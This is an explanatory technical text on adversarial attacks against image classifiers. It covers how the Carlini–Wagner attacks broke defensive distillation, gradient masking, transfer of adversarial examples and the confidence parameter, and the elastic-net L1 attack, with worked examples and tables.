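Newer minimum-norm attacks such as DDN avoid the search over c by adjusting the permitted size of the change during a single run of gradient descent. They reduce this limit whenever the image fools the network and increase it whenever the image doesn't.

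## How the attack defeated defensive distillation

Defensive distillation had almost completely stopped JSMA on MNIST. In 2016 Carlini and Wagner broke it twice by attacking defended networks directly, first with a modified JSMA and then with the three attacks from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness*. A third method, which transfers adversarial examples from an undefended network, depends on the confidence parameter κ. The defence made the logits so large that the gradients most attacks relied on rounded to zero, but adversarial examples still existed almost as close to the original images as before.

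### Training at one temperature and testing at another

Distillation began as a way to pass on what a large network had learned to a smaller, cheaper one. It uses a softmax with an extra constant T, the temperature, which divides every logit:

F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. At T = 10, the logits 4, 2 and 1 from the earlier example give probabilities of 0.391, 0.320 and 0.289. As T grows without limit, the probabilities approach equality.

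The defensive version keeps both networks the same size and has four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the correct labels with the softmax at a high temperature T.
2. Run the teacher on every training image, still at temperature T, and record its probabilities as "soft labels".
3. Train a second network with the same architecture on the soft labels, again at temperature T.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

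### The case for the defence

Papernot and colleagues argued that ordinary labels make a network overconfident, because training pushes the probability of every class but one towards zero. For a badly written 7 that looks like a 1, a soft label might instead give 0.6 to 7 and 0.4 to 1 to reflect the resemblance. They expected a network trained on such labels to fit individual images less tightly and to behave more smoothly between them.

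They also had a mathematical argument about sensitivity. The derivative of a class probability with respect to a pixel xⱼ is

∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ = (Fᵢ/T) · Σₗ Fₗ · (∂Zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂Zₗ/∂xⱼ)

For fixed logits, a higher T makes this derivative smaller, so a small change to a pixel has less effect on the output. The fourth step sets T back to 1, but Papernot and colleagues thought the benefit would remain because the reduced sensitivity was already encoded in the weights. They called this an intuition that needed further formal analysis. They also acknowledged that perfect training would make the second network identical to the first, so any benefit had to come from imperfect training.

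Their experiments seemed to support all this. On CIFAR-10, 4,763 of the 10,000 test images had a mean gradient above 0.001 without distillation, and only 172 did at T = 100. JSMA's success rate also fell steeply with temperature:

| Temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

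The row for T = 1 doesn't fit the argument about soft labels. At that temperature the method still trains a second network on the first network's probabilities, yet JSMA succeeded about as often as it did with no defence, so the protection evidently came from the temperature.

Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, tested defensive distillation without the teacher. They trained a single network on ordinary labels at a high temperature, then set the temperature to 1 for testing. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this network was as accurate as one trained with full defensive distillation and resisted attacks equally well.

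### Logits a hundred times larger

The sensitivity argument wrongly assumes that the logits stay fixed when the temperature changes. Training with cross-entropy moves the network's probabilities closer to the labels. If the softmax divides every logit by 100, the network can reach the same probabilities by making its logits 100 times larger. The derivatives ∂Z/∂x then grow by the same factor, which cancels the 1/T in the formula. When the defender sets the temperature back to 1, the large logits go into the softmax undivided.

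Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the absolute values of the logits (their L1 norm) averaged 5.8 on the ordinary network and 482 on one distilled at T = 100, about 83 times as much. Katzir and Elovici found logits roughly 15 times larger at T = 30 on a two-class version of MNIST, so the factor isn't always close to T.

The original paper already contained a sign of this. Papernot and colleagues reported a confidence score for CIFAR-10, the average probability given to the predicted class, with misclassified images counted as zero. This score rose from 71.85% at T = 1 to 81.06% at T = 20. The network distilled at T = 20 classified 81.39% of images correctly, so its average probability for those correct answers must have been about 99.6%. The researchers saw the rise as a benefit, though soft labels were meant to discourage overconfidence.

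A two-class example shows how this affects an attack. Suppose the original class's logit exceeds the target's by 5 on an ordinary network and by 500 on a distilled one. The table gives the probabilities and the size of several slopes, each with respect to one logit. The last column gives the values in 32-bit arithmetic, where the smallest positive number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵.

| Quantity | Gap of 5 | Gap of 500, exact | Gap of 500, 32-bit |
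|---|---|---|---|
| Original class's probability | 0.9933 | 1 − 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸ | 1 |
| Target's probability | 0.0067 | 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸ | 0 |
| Slope of the target's probability | 0.0066 | 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸ | 0 |
| Slope of cross-entropy, untargeted | 0.0067 | 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸ | 0 |
| Slope of the logit margin | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An attack that multiplies its pixel gradients by one of the zeros has no direction to follow. Papernot and colleagues also worked in 32-bit arithmetic, and at T = 100 they found a mean gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, against 8 without distillation. The 32-bit format cannot store numbers that small at full precision. The reduction "by a factor of 10³⁰" in their abstract therefore mostly measures how far the softmax had saturated, and is little evidence of how smooth the classifier had become.

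The margin still has a slope of 1 per logit, but each logit now responds 100 times as strongly to the pixels, so the margin's pixel gradient is also 100 times larger. As in the linear example for the L2 attack, the search over c offsets this by finding a value 100 times smaller, and the distance stays the same.

### Which attacks lost their gradient

Carlini and Wagner report that every earlier attack they tried failed on the distilled networks. They attribute the failure of L-BFGS and DeepFool to gradients that were almost always zero in 32-bit arithmetic. L-BFGS worked again when they gave it the logit-based loss. It also worked with the old cross-entropy loss if the logits were divided by T before the softmax. So the optimiser was adequate, and the new attack succeeded on distilled networks mainly because of its loss.

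Their explanation needs a qualification, because L-BFGS minimises the cross-entropy for the *target*. As Katzir and Elovici point out, this loss keeps a slope close to −1 when the target's probability is near zero, so a distilled network shouldn't hide it. The result probably depends on how the code computes the loss. If it takes the logarithm of a target probability that has been computed as exactly zero, the loss is infinite and its gradient unusable. Computing the loss directly from the logits avoids this problem.

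In two later experiments, simple targeted attacks succeeded against distilled networks. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, distilled networks at T = 50 for MNIST, for photographs of house numbers and for notMNIST, a collection of letters in different typefaces. On MNIST and notMNIST, the untargeted fast gradient sign method usually returned the original image unchanged, because the gradient had rounded to zero and so had no sign. With the targeted version, the gradients no longer vanished, and the distilled networks were about as vulnerable as the other networks in the study. Katzir and Elovici got the same result on two-class MNIST at T = 30, with both the single-step and the iterated targeted attack.

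Katzir and Elovici's proof covers only attacks that follow the cross-entropy of the correct class, so it does not support their conclusion that defensive distillation gives "complete protection" against untargeted attacks. An attacker who wants any wrong label can instead use a logit margin, or run a targeted attack towards each wrong class and keep the result closest to the original input.

They also argue that no defence can block targeted attacks without making the network unable to learn, since a targeted attack computes the same kind of gradient as training does when the labels change. But a useful gradient only gives the attacker a direction, and if the nearest adversarial example is far away, the attacker still has to change the input a lot.

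### Why JSMA failed on the logits too

Papernot and colleagues first described JSMA with logits (JSMA-Z), but used the softmax probabilities (JSMA-F) when they tested distillation. Carlini and Wagner learned of the change by writing to them. JSMA-F fails on a distilled network because the derivatives of the probabilities round to zero.

JSMA-Z has no vanishing gradient, but it also fails. Carlini and Wagner blame the way it adds up the other classes' logits as if they all mattered equally. Suppose the original class has a logit of 10, the target 5 and a third class −100. Changing one pair of pixels would raise the target by 10 and the third class by 15. The logits would then be 10, 15 and −85, and the target would win with a probability of 0.993. But JSMA-Z rejects this pair because it requires the sum of the other logits to fall, and the third class raises that sum by 15, even though it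 still has practically no chance of winning.

Carlini and Wagner say that distillation magnifies this weakness by enlarging the logits, but scale alone can't be the reason. JSMA-Z checks the signs of two sums and ranks pairs of pixels by the product of those sums. Multiplying every logit by 100 changes neither the signs nor the ranking, so JSMA-Z would pick the same pixels and succeed just as often. The distilled network must therefore differ from an ordinary one in some other way, perhaps in how the logits of the unlikely classes respond to the pixels.

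### The first break, July 2016

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner repaired JSMA with a few small changes. They went back to the probabilities but divided the logits by T first, so that the softmax no longer saturated:

F̂(x) = softmax(Z(x)/T)

They also replaced the product in JSMA's ranking with a difference, and searched for one pixel at a time instead of pairs. The attack then changes the pixel p with the largest value of

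2·∂F̂ₜ/∂xₚ − Σⱼ ∂F̂ⱼ/∂xₚ

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their derivatives add up to 0 and the second term in this rule disappears. The rule reduces to twice the slope of the target's probability, so the attack picks the pixel that raises that probability fastest. The best pair is therefore the two best single pixels, which explains why Carlini and Wagner lost no accuracy by dropping the much slower search over pairs.

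On an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, the modified attack reached its target 96.4% of the time and changed 36.4 pixels on average. (The paper gives this as 4.7% of 768 pixels, but an MNIST image has 784.) The attack also worked at the other temperatures Carlini and Wagner tried between 1 and 100. On an ordinary network it succeeded only 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. They had tuned the attack to distilled networks, so the comparison is not entirely fair, as they acknowledge, and it doesn't show that distillation made the network weaker. The results do show that the earlier 0.45% success rate came from a weakness in JSMA.

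### The Carlini–Wagner attack on distilled networks

For the second break, Carlini and Wagner distilled networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 at T = 100, the temperature at which JSMA had done worst. All three of their attacks succeeded on every image without being adapted to the defence. The table compares the mean distortion for random targets on distilled and ordinary networks.

| Norm and dataset | Ordinary | Distilled | Increase |
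|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 16 | 19 | 19% |
| L0, CIFAR-10 | 13 | 15 | 15% |
| L2, MNIST | 1.76 | 2.2 | 25% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 82% |
| L-infinity, MNIST | 0.16 | 0.18 | 13% |
| L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 77% |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation "has added almost no value", with the L0 and L2 attacks doing slightly worse than before and the L-infinity attack about the same. This fairly describes the L0 results and the MNIST results, but it understates the difference on CIFAR-10, where the average L2 and L-infinity distortions nearly doubled. For the easiest target, the L2 distortion more than doubled, from 0.17 to 0.36.

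One published figure that makes the distilled network look easier to attack is almost certainly a misprint. For the easiest target on CIFAR-10, the mean L-infinity change is listed as 0.0092 on the ordinary network and 0.002 on the distilled one. The smallest change an image file can store is 0.0039, so if the distilled network was right on about 80% of images, its mean can't have been below about 0.003.

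Even where distillation increased the distortion, the changes stayed very small. An L2 change of 0.60, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, moves each by less than three of the 256 levels. Some of the increase may also not be real robustness. The measured distances are upper bounds on the smallest change that would work, so the attack may have searched less well on distilled networks, and any two separately trained networks will differ somewhat.

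Using JSMA, Papernot and colleagues had found that defensive distillation caused a nearly ninefold rise in the share of MNIST pixels an attacker had to change for the easiest target. Against the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack, distillation raised the number of pixels only from 8.5 to 10, or from 1.1% to 1.3% of the image.

### Temperature and distance

Carlini and Wagner also repeated the temperature experiment on MNIST, with networks distilled at temperatures from 1 to 100. As in the original work, their version of JSMA succeeded less often as the temperature rose. For their own L2 attack, the correlation between the temperature and the mean distance to an adversarial example was −0.05, practically zero. This distance should have grown if a higher temperature had made the network more robust.

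A correlation coefficient measures how well a straight line fits, so it could miss a small jump at low temperatures followed by a plateau. Even so, the result is nothing like JSMA's fall from 91% to 0.45% over the same range. It also makes temperature a less likely cause of the 25% increase in L2 distortion on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner didn't publish the same test for CIFAR-10, where the increase was much larger and its cause matters more.

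### The unexplained result for fast gradient sign

Fast gradient sign at first fails on a distilled network because the gradients are zero. Dividing the logits by T should restore them, as it did for L-BFGS and JSMA, but Carlini and Wagner write that distillation remained effective against fast gradient sign and that they could not explain why.

*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, the source they cite for this result, doesn't describe any rescaling. It reports that the ordinary attack's success rate on MNIST with ε = 0.3 fell from 88.03% without distillation to less than 1.5% at T = 100. Rounding is enough to explain that fall.

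The later experiments make the disagreement harder to explain, because the targeted version worked in them without rescaling. Part of the disagreement may come from different definitions of success. Carlini and Wagner required the chosen label, which fast gradient sign produced for only 42% of random targets on an undefended MNIST network. Ross and Doshi-Velez measured accuracy, so any wrong label counted as a success for the attack. Katzir and Elovici used two classes, so the only wrong label was the target. A single large step may often push an image out of its class without moving it into the intended one.

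### The defenders' reply

In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) conceded that attackers could evade the original defence. They attributed this to adversarial examples transferring from undefended models, and to distillation having stopped particular attacks by removing the gradients they used, without reducing the network's errors. They proposed a new version that keeps the temperature at 1 throughout and adds an outlier class for suspicious inputs.

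The first network now has a different job, which is to measure uncertainty. Papernot and McDaniel run it about 20 times on each training image, each time with a different random selection of neurons switched off (a technique called dropout). The more the logits vary between runs, the larger the uncertainty σ(x). The second network then trains on labels that divide the probability between the correct class and the outlier class:

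outlier class: α·σ(x)/σₘₐₓ
correct class: 1 − α·σ(x)/σₘₐₓ

With α set to 0.9, an image with half the maximum uncertainty gets 0.55 for its correct class and 0.45 for the outlier class. The most uncertain image gets 0.1 and 0.9, so the network learns to reject it.

They also added a term to the training loss to counter very small changes. It uses the same logit margin as the Carlini–Wagner attack, with the correct class in place of the target, and was presumably meant to reward a clear lead for that class. The printed formula can't do this because, with their κ of 40, the term is constant unless a wrong class leads by more than 40 logits.

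On MNIST, the new network was 97.28% accurate, against 98.41% for an undefended one, and rejected fewer than 1% of ordinary images. Papernot and McDaniel attacked it with a fast gradient method, JSMA and an optimisation attack based on Carlini and Wagner's. The network corrected or rejected most adversarial examples from the first two attacks with an L2 size below 4. They report that an "evasion window" remained for the third attack when the attacker set κ between 2 and 2.5.

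This evidence is weak support for the new defence. The Carlini–Wagner attack needs an average L2 change of only 1.76 on an ordinary MNIST network, so resisting much cruder attacks up to a size of 4 shows little about how close the nearest adversarial examples are. Of the three attacks, only the strongest still got through. Papernot and McDaniel call their evaluation preliminary. Their best argument is that examples made on a substitute model did about as well as direct attacks, which suggests that the new network was not merely hiding its gradients.

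### Gradient masking

This kind of failure is called gradient masking. The term comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which Papernot and McDaniel themselves co-wrote. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) defines it as any defence that breaks attacks by making the gradient useless. The gradient may be too small, as in distillation, or too noisy, or it may point in the wrong direction. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker who finds another way to search can still reach them.

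Defenders can mask gradients without intending to. Papernot and colleagues wanted a smoother classifier and took the tiny gradients as proof that they had one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore uses a separate term, "obfuscated gradients", for defences whose design necessarily masks gradients. Several such defences appeared after distillation. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) notes a comparison with reward hacking, in which a learning system earns a high score without doing the task it was meant to learn.

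Measures of robustness that don't involve an attack can fail in the same way. The CLEVER score uses a network's gradients to estimate how large a change is needed to fool it. Masked gradients make this estimate too high, so it isn't a true lower bound on the size of an adversarial change.

Some signs of masking are visible without a new attack. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists several properties that a network with healthy gradients should have:

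- Attacks with full access to the network do better than attacks without it.
- Attacks that use gradients do better than attacks that don't.
- A larger permitted change gives a higher success rate.
- An attack with no limit on the change always succeeds.

Defensive distillation fails a basic test, which is that an attacker with complete knowledge of a network should do at least as well as one who has never seen its weights. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that fast gradient sign examples made on the distilled MNIST network fooled no network, while examples made on other networks readily fooled the distilled one. This can't happen if the defence has moved adversarial examples further from the original inputs.

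## The confidence parameter and transfer between models

The third way to break defensive distillation is to transfer adversarial examples from an ordinary network, which doesn't require the defended network's gradients. Examples made with κ = 0 transfer poorly because they lie almost exactly on the first network's decision boundary, and a second network's boundary is rarely in quite the same place. A higher κ produces examples further inside the target class.

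### What κ does to the loss

The logit-margin loss is the largest non-target logit minus the target logit, but it cannot fall below −κ. Once the target logit exceeds all others by κ, the loss is constant and only the distance term still has a gradient.

The linear example for the L2 attack had a logit margin of 4 and a gradient norm of 2. At a distance s in the best direction, the objective is

s² + c·max(4 − 2s, −κ)

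With κ = 0, the solution was at distance 2 and needed a c of at least 2. With κ = 2, the loss reaches its floor when 4 − 2s = −2, which is at distance 3. As before, a smaller c stops the image early, at s = c, so c must now be at least 3. For a margin m and a gradient norm g,

distance = (m + κ)/g
smallest successful c = 2(m + κ)/g²

The lead required by a high κ can also be impossible to reach. The 400 pixels in the example start at mid-grey, so each can rise by at most 0.5, and turning them all white gives the target a lead of 16. With κ = 17, the attack changes the label easily but never reaches the required lead, so it fails at every c. A falling success rate at high κ therefore doesn't mean the network has become harder to fool.

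κ is in logit units, so its meaning depends on the network. If all the logits in the example were 100 times larger, the margin would be 400 and the gradient norm 200. Setting κ to 2 would then move the solution only from 2 to 2.01, and reaching distance 3 would take a κ of 200. Logits on the network distilled at T = 100 were about 83 times as large as on the ordinary one, so a κ of 20 there corresponds to roughly 0.24 on the ordinary network. Two papers that both use κ = 20 may be asking for very different levels of confidence.

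### Why a larger lead helps on another network

Suppose a second network has the same margin and gradient norm as the first, but its gradient points in a somewhat different direction. If a is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, moving in the first network's best direction lowers the second network's margin by only 2a per unit of distance, so the second network's boundary lies at distance 2/a in that direction. The table gives the lowest a at which examples reach that boundary.

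| κ | Distance | Lowest a |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 10 | 0.2 |

With κ = 0, the adversarial example reaches the second boundary only if the two gradients agree perfectly. With κ = 4, a cosine of 0.5 is enough, but the change is twice as large. If the cosine is below 0.2, no κ works, because every pixel turns white before the image reaches the second boundary. Real networks are not linear, but this linear case shows that transfer can be improved either by moving further in the same direction, which is what raising κ does, or by finding a direction that both networks share.

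### The 2016 transfer experiments

Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks, each on half of the training data, made adversarial examples on one and tested them on the other. As they raised κ from 0 to 40, the share of examples that transferred rose linearly until κ = 20, then levelled off at nearly 100%. They measured transfer in two ways, counting either any wrong label on the second network or only the label the attacker had chosen.

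Carlini and Wagner then repeated the experiment with a second network trained by defensive distillation at T = 100. The examples transferred again, but the rate reached 100% only at κ = 40. The distilled network's larger logits can't explain this, because κ is measured on the ordinary network in both experiments. They note the difference but don't explain it. The distilled network's boundary may lie further away in these directions, which would fit the 25% larger distortion that their direct L2 attack needed on MNIST. The two networks' gradients may also be less similar than in the first experiment.

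*An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reported a similar result for a new attack that keeps κ but uses a different optimiser. The test used 9,000 MNIST examples per attack for each value of κ, and a network distilled at T = 100. The new attack hardly ever transferred at low κ and transferred most often at κ = 50. Above that, its success fell for average and worst-case targets, because examples with such high confidence were hard to make even on the undefended network. The linear example has the same limit, since its pixels can't change beyond their allowed range.

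Neither experiment separates the effect of confidence from the effect of the size of the change. A higher κ produces a larger change, and a larger change might fool a second network whatever its direction. Carlini and Wagner don't report the distortion of their examples at κ = 20 or 40. *TREND* (2020), a paper on designing robust ensembles, reports that raising κ from 0 to 30 for its own examples improved transfer and increased both the L2 and the L-infinity distortion.

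### A transfer test for defences

Carlini and Wagner argue that any robust defence must break transfer, since an attacker could otherwise make adversarial examples on an easily attacked network and reuse them on the defended one. They therefore ask defenders to test the defended network directly with a powerful attack, and to show that high-confidence adversarial examples made on an undefended network fail on the defended one.

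The transfer test works even when a defence blocks gradients completely, because the attacker never computes a gradient through the defended network, which only classifies the finished images. The rounding that hides a distilled network's gradients doesn't change which logit is largest, so an example beyond the network's decision boundary still fools it.

If the examples transfer, the defence has failed for changes of that size. Carlini and Wagner set no upper limit on κ or on the distortion, so the changes can be large. At κ = 16, the linear example turns 400 grey pixels white, a change that no one should expect a classifier to ignore. The test is much more informative if the tester reports the distortion alongside κ.

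If the examples don't transfer, the tester can conclude much less. They may have stopped raising κ too soon, as someone testing distillation could have done by stopping well short of 40. The defended network may also have adversarial examples just as close to the original images, but in directions that the undefended network's gradient doesn't point to.

Wu, Cinà and colleagues (2025) show in *HORNET* that a failure to transfer can be misleading. They made L-infinity examples on an undefended CIFAR-10 network and tested them on four defended ones. The Carlini–Wagner attack, at default settings and so without a raised κ, fooled the source network every time but the defended networks only 0% to 5.2% of the time. The 5.2% rate was on a network whose defence obscures its gradients.

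Their own method starts from the same undefended network and uses projected gradient descent, doubling the permitted change until the result fools the target and then searching for the smallest limit that still works. It uses up to 20 queries to the target. This method fooled the same four networks 93.5% to 100% of the time. The comparison favours the new method, because it gets feedback from the target and can keep enlarging the change. Still, the near-zero rates for the Carlini–Wagner attack clearly did not indicate whether transferable examples existed. An attacker could search over κ with the same kind of feedback, but Wu and colleagues did not try this.

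### Larger images and commercial services

On larger images, raising κ has improved transfer much less than on MNIST. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tested transfer between 18 ImageNet networks. A higher κ improved the transfer of the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack only slightly and reduced its success on the source network. The attack still transferred worse than iterated fast gradient sign and the elastic-net attack.

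In *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), Mao, Fu and colleagues attacked image-recognition services run by Amazon, Google, Baidu and Alibaba. Their main comparison covered nine attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack, run with κ at 0, was among the worst at causing misclassification. With VGG networks as the source, its misclassification rate was about 22 percentage points lower than that of the single-step fast gradient sign method. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that a larger κ might have suited an attacker better, but they wanted a fair comparison with attacks that have no such setting.

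They then varied κ separately. On one source network, raising it from 60 to 200 did not improve transfer to Amazon's service, and the attack produced roughly a quarter fewer examples within its fixed number of iterations. Across examples from all the attacks, the target class's lead in logits predicted transfer poorly (p = 0.303), while the gap between the two highest probabilities predicted it better (p = 0.002). They conclude that κ is neither a good measure of transferability nor a good way to increase it.

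The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The probability gap levels off quickly: with two classes, a lead of 2 logits gives a gap of 0.76, and a lead of 20 gives a gap within a hundred-millionth of 1. The gap is therefore effectively constant between κ = 60 and κ = 200, so if transfer follows the gap, raising κ in that range could not have improved it. Raising κ could still help at lower values, as the 2016 experiment found. Pooling examples from different source networks also biases the comparison against the logit lead, because each network has its own logit scale. The probability gap depends on scale too, although Mao and colleagues call it "scaling-insensitive". Multiplying all logits by 100 would raise a gap of 0.76 to effectively 1.

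Their results also support the suspicion that a high κ helps partly because it makes a larger change to the image. Across the attacks, the correlation between L2 distortion and the misclassification rate exceeded 0.8. They also tried moving every pixel value up or down by 0.1 at random, redrawing up to 1,000 times until the image fooled the source network. These images, made without any gradient, fooled Google's service 39.1% of the time and Amazon's 16.5%.

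### Attacks built to transfer

Recent comparisons of transfer attacks don't settle whether κ helps on current image models. Wu and colleagues left κ at its default. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) doesn't include Carlini–Wagner among the gradient-based attacks it compares. The direct evidence for larger images therefore appears to end in 2022, and it suggests small gains at best.

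Wang and colleagues show how much purpose-built attacks have improved. They made untargeted examples from 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs on one network, ResNet-50, changing each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table gives the percentage of these images that each network misclassified. ViT is a vision transformer, which has a very different design from ResNet-50.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | ViT | Adversarially trained network |
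|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated fast gradient sign | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 | 39.7 |
| The same with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 | 40.6 |
| MEF | 99.3 | 95.3 | 68.4 | 47.6 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 98.8 | 90.6 | 60.9 |

MEF looks for adversarial examples in flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the image barely affect it. OPS computes gradients through many randomly altered versions of the source network and the image. Both look for a direction that doesn't depend on the details of one network, which corresponds to raising a in the linear example. Iterated fast gradient sign also pushes the loss as high as it can within the budget, yet it transfers badly, which Wang and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the source network. A strong result on the source is evidently not enough to ensure transfer, which is a reason to doubt that a high κ alone would fool a vision transformer.

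The percentages in the last column include every wrong label, even those the network would give without an attack, so much of the 40% for the weaker attacks is probably ordinary error.

These attacks also make far larger changes than the Carlini–Wagner attack at κ = 0. Moving every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by 16 levels gives an L2 distance of about 24, while the Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average of 0.96 for a random target on ImageNet. A fair test would raise κ until the distortions matched, but none of these comparisons does that.

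Transferring a chosen label is still much harder than transferring any wrong label. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) tested targeted transfer between ImageNet networks, again with a limit of 16 levels. Its baseline pushes up the target's logit with no floor on the loss, so it resembles a margin loss with an unlimited κ. On average, the baseline made other networks output the chosen label 2.1% to 38.6% of the time, depending on the source network. Attacking separate regions of the image as well as the whole image raised this to between 8.4% and 49.7%, still well below the near-perfect targeted transfer between two MNIST networks in 2016.

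## The elastic-net attack: adding an L1 penalty

Carlini and Wagner wrote attacks for L0, L2 and L-infinity, but none for L1, the sum of the absolute changes. Chen and colleagues introduced one in 2017, the elastic-net attack (EAD). It keeps the logit-margin loss and the search over c, and adds an L1 penalty to the L2 objective. The name comes from a regression method that uses the same two penalties to select features. EAD's changes are usually larger than the L2 attack's when measured in L2, but much smaller in L1.

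### The objective

EAD solves

minimise c·f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²
subject to x + δ ∈ [0,1]ⁿ

where f is the logit-margin loss and β is the weight of the L1 penalty. Setting β to 0 leaves the Carlini–Wagner L2 objective, which is why *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) calls the L2 attack a special case of EAD. This is true of the objective, but the two attacks use different optimisers.

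The L1 penalty makes the change sparse because it adds β to the objective per unit of change, even for very small changes, where the squared L2 term adds almost nothing. If the loss falls by gᵢ per unit of change in pixel i, changing that pixel lowers the objective only when c·gᵢ is greater than β. The best change is then (c·gᵢ − β)/2, as long as the pixel stays within its range.

The four-pixel example for the L0 attack had a logit margin of 1.8, which fell by 4, 3, 2 and 1 per unit of change in pixels A, B, C and D respectively. The table gives the best change that closes this margin for three values of β.

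| β | A | B | C | D | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.240 | 0.180 | 0.120 | 0.060 | 0.600 | 0.329 |
| 0.2 | 0.272 | 0.179 | 0.086 | 0 | 0.538 | 0.337 |
| 1 | 0.348 | 0.136 | 0 | 0 | 0.484 | 0.374 |

As β rises, the attack stops changing the least useful pixels and changes A more to compensate. The L1 distortion falls, while the L2 distortion and the largest single change rise.

### The solver

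The L1 penalty has a corner at zero, where its slope jumps from −β to β. Ordinary gradient descent handles such corners badly, because it tends to step across zero instead of stopping there. Chen and colleagues therefore used the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA), which takes a gradient step on the smooth part of the objective and deals with the L1 term separately. For one value of c, their version with momentum works like this:

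1. Start at the original image.
2. Take a gradient step of size α on c·f plus the squared L2 distance, ignoring the L1 term.
3. Compare each pixel with its original value. If it differs by β or less, reset it to the original. Otherwise move it back towards the original by β, and clip it to the range from 0 to 1.
4. If the network gives the resulting image the target label, keep the image as a candidate.
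5. Extrapolate from the last two images to get the starting point for the next step. At iteration k, counting from zero, add k/(k + 3) times the latest movement.
6. Go back to step 2, for 1,000 iterations in total.

The attack then searches over c by repeating the run with other values, as in the L2 attack. It doesn't need the tanh substitution because step 3 keeps the pixels in range. The extrapolated point in step 5 can lie slightly outside the range, but it never becomes a candidate.

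Step 3 produces exact zeros, which is why *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes EAD as a "sparsity-induced C&W attack". Each iteration shrinks a pixel's change by β, so the pixel stays changed only if the gradient keeps restoring that amount. A pixel that has been reset can change again later if its gradient grows, unlike a pixel frozen by the L0 attack.

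### A stronger penalty than the formula states

By default, β is 0.001 and α starts at 0.01. Suppose c·gᵢ is 0.4 for one pixel and 0.06 for another. The first gradient step multiplies these values by α, so it changes the pixels by 0.0040 and 0.0006. Step 3 then shrinks the first change to 0.0030 and resets the second pixel to its original value.

But according to the objective, both pixels should change, because 0.4 and 0.06 are both far greater than β. The discrepancy comes from the size of the shrinkage. Each iteration of a standard proximal gradient method, the family to which ISTA belongs, minimises a local approximation of the objective:

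∇g(y)·(z − y) + ‖z − y‖₂²/(2α) + β‖z − x‖₁

Here g is the smooth part of the objective, y the current point and z the next one. Multiplying by α and completing the square gives, apart from a constant,

½‖z − (y − α∇g(y))‖₂² + αβ‖z − x‖₁

The correct threshold after a step of size α is therefore αβ, not β. The table shows the difference for the two pixels. The final changes are calculated with α, c and the slopes held constant.

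| | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| c·gᵢ | 0.4 | 0.06 |
| Change after the first gradient step | 0.0040 | 0.0006 |
| After shrinking by β, as in EAD | 0.0030 | 0 |
| After shrinking by αβ, the standard step | 0.00399 | 0.00059 |
| Final change in EAD | 0.150 | 0 |
| Final change with the standard step | 0.1995 | 0.0295 |

EAD's final changes to the input are the solution for an L1 penalty of β/α, which starts at 0.1, 100 times the stated β. Because α shrinks during the run, the effective penalty keeps rising, so the solver doesn't minimise any one fixed objective. If α falls in proportion to 1/√k, the penalty reaches 1 after 100 iterations.

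The paper's supplementary proof of optimality doesn't resolve this. It correctly shows that shrinking by β minimises half the squared distance plus β times the L1 norm, but then applies that result after a gradient step of size α without multiplying the penalty by α, which is valid only if α is 1.

The mistake doesn't invalidate the results, because Chen and colleagues measured the distortion of the finished images. But anyone who reimplements the attack with a standard solver would need a β at least 100 times larger to get similar sparsity. The mistake may also explain why a large β can increase L1 distortion. On CIFAR-10, with the final image chosen for its L1 distortion, raising β from 0.005 to 0.05 increased the mean from 5.15 to 6.57. Chen and colleagues blame excessive shrinking, and at β = 0.05 the effective penalty starts at 5.

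### Why tanh with Adam barely responds to β

Chen and colleagues also added the L1 penalty to the original Carlini–Wagner method. The table gives the mean L1 distortion for random targets.

| Dataset | β | tanh with Adam | EAD's solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 22.46 | 22.63 |
| MNIST | 0.0001 | 23.11 | 20.98 |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 22.27 | 13.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 13.62 | 13.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 13.64 | 10.40 |
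| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 11.51 | 8.11 |

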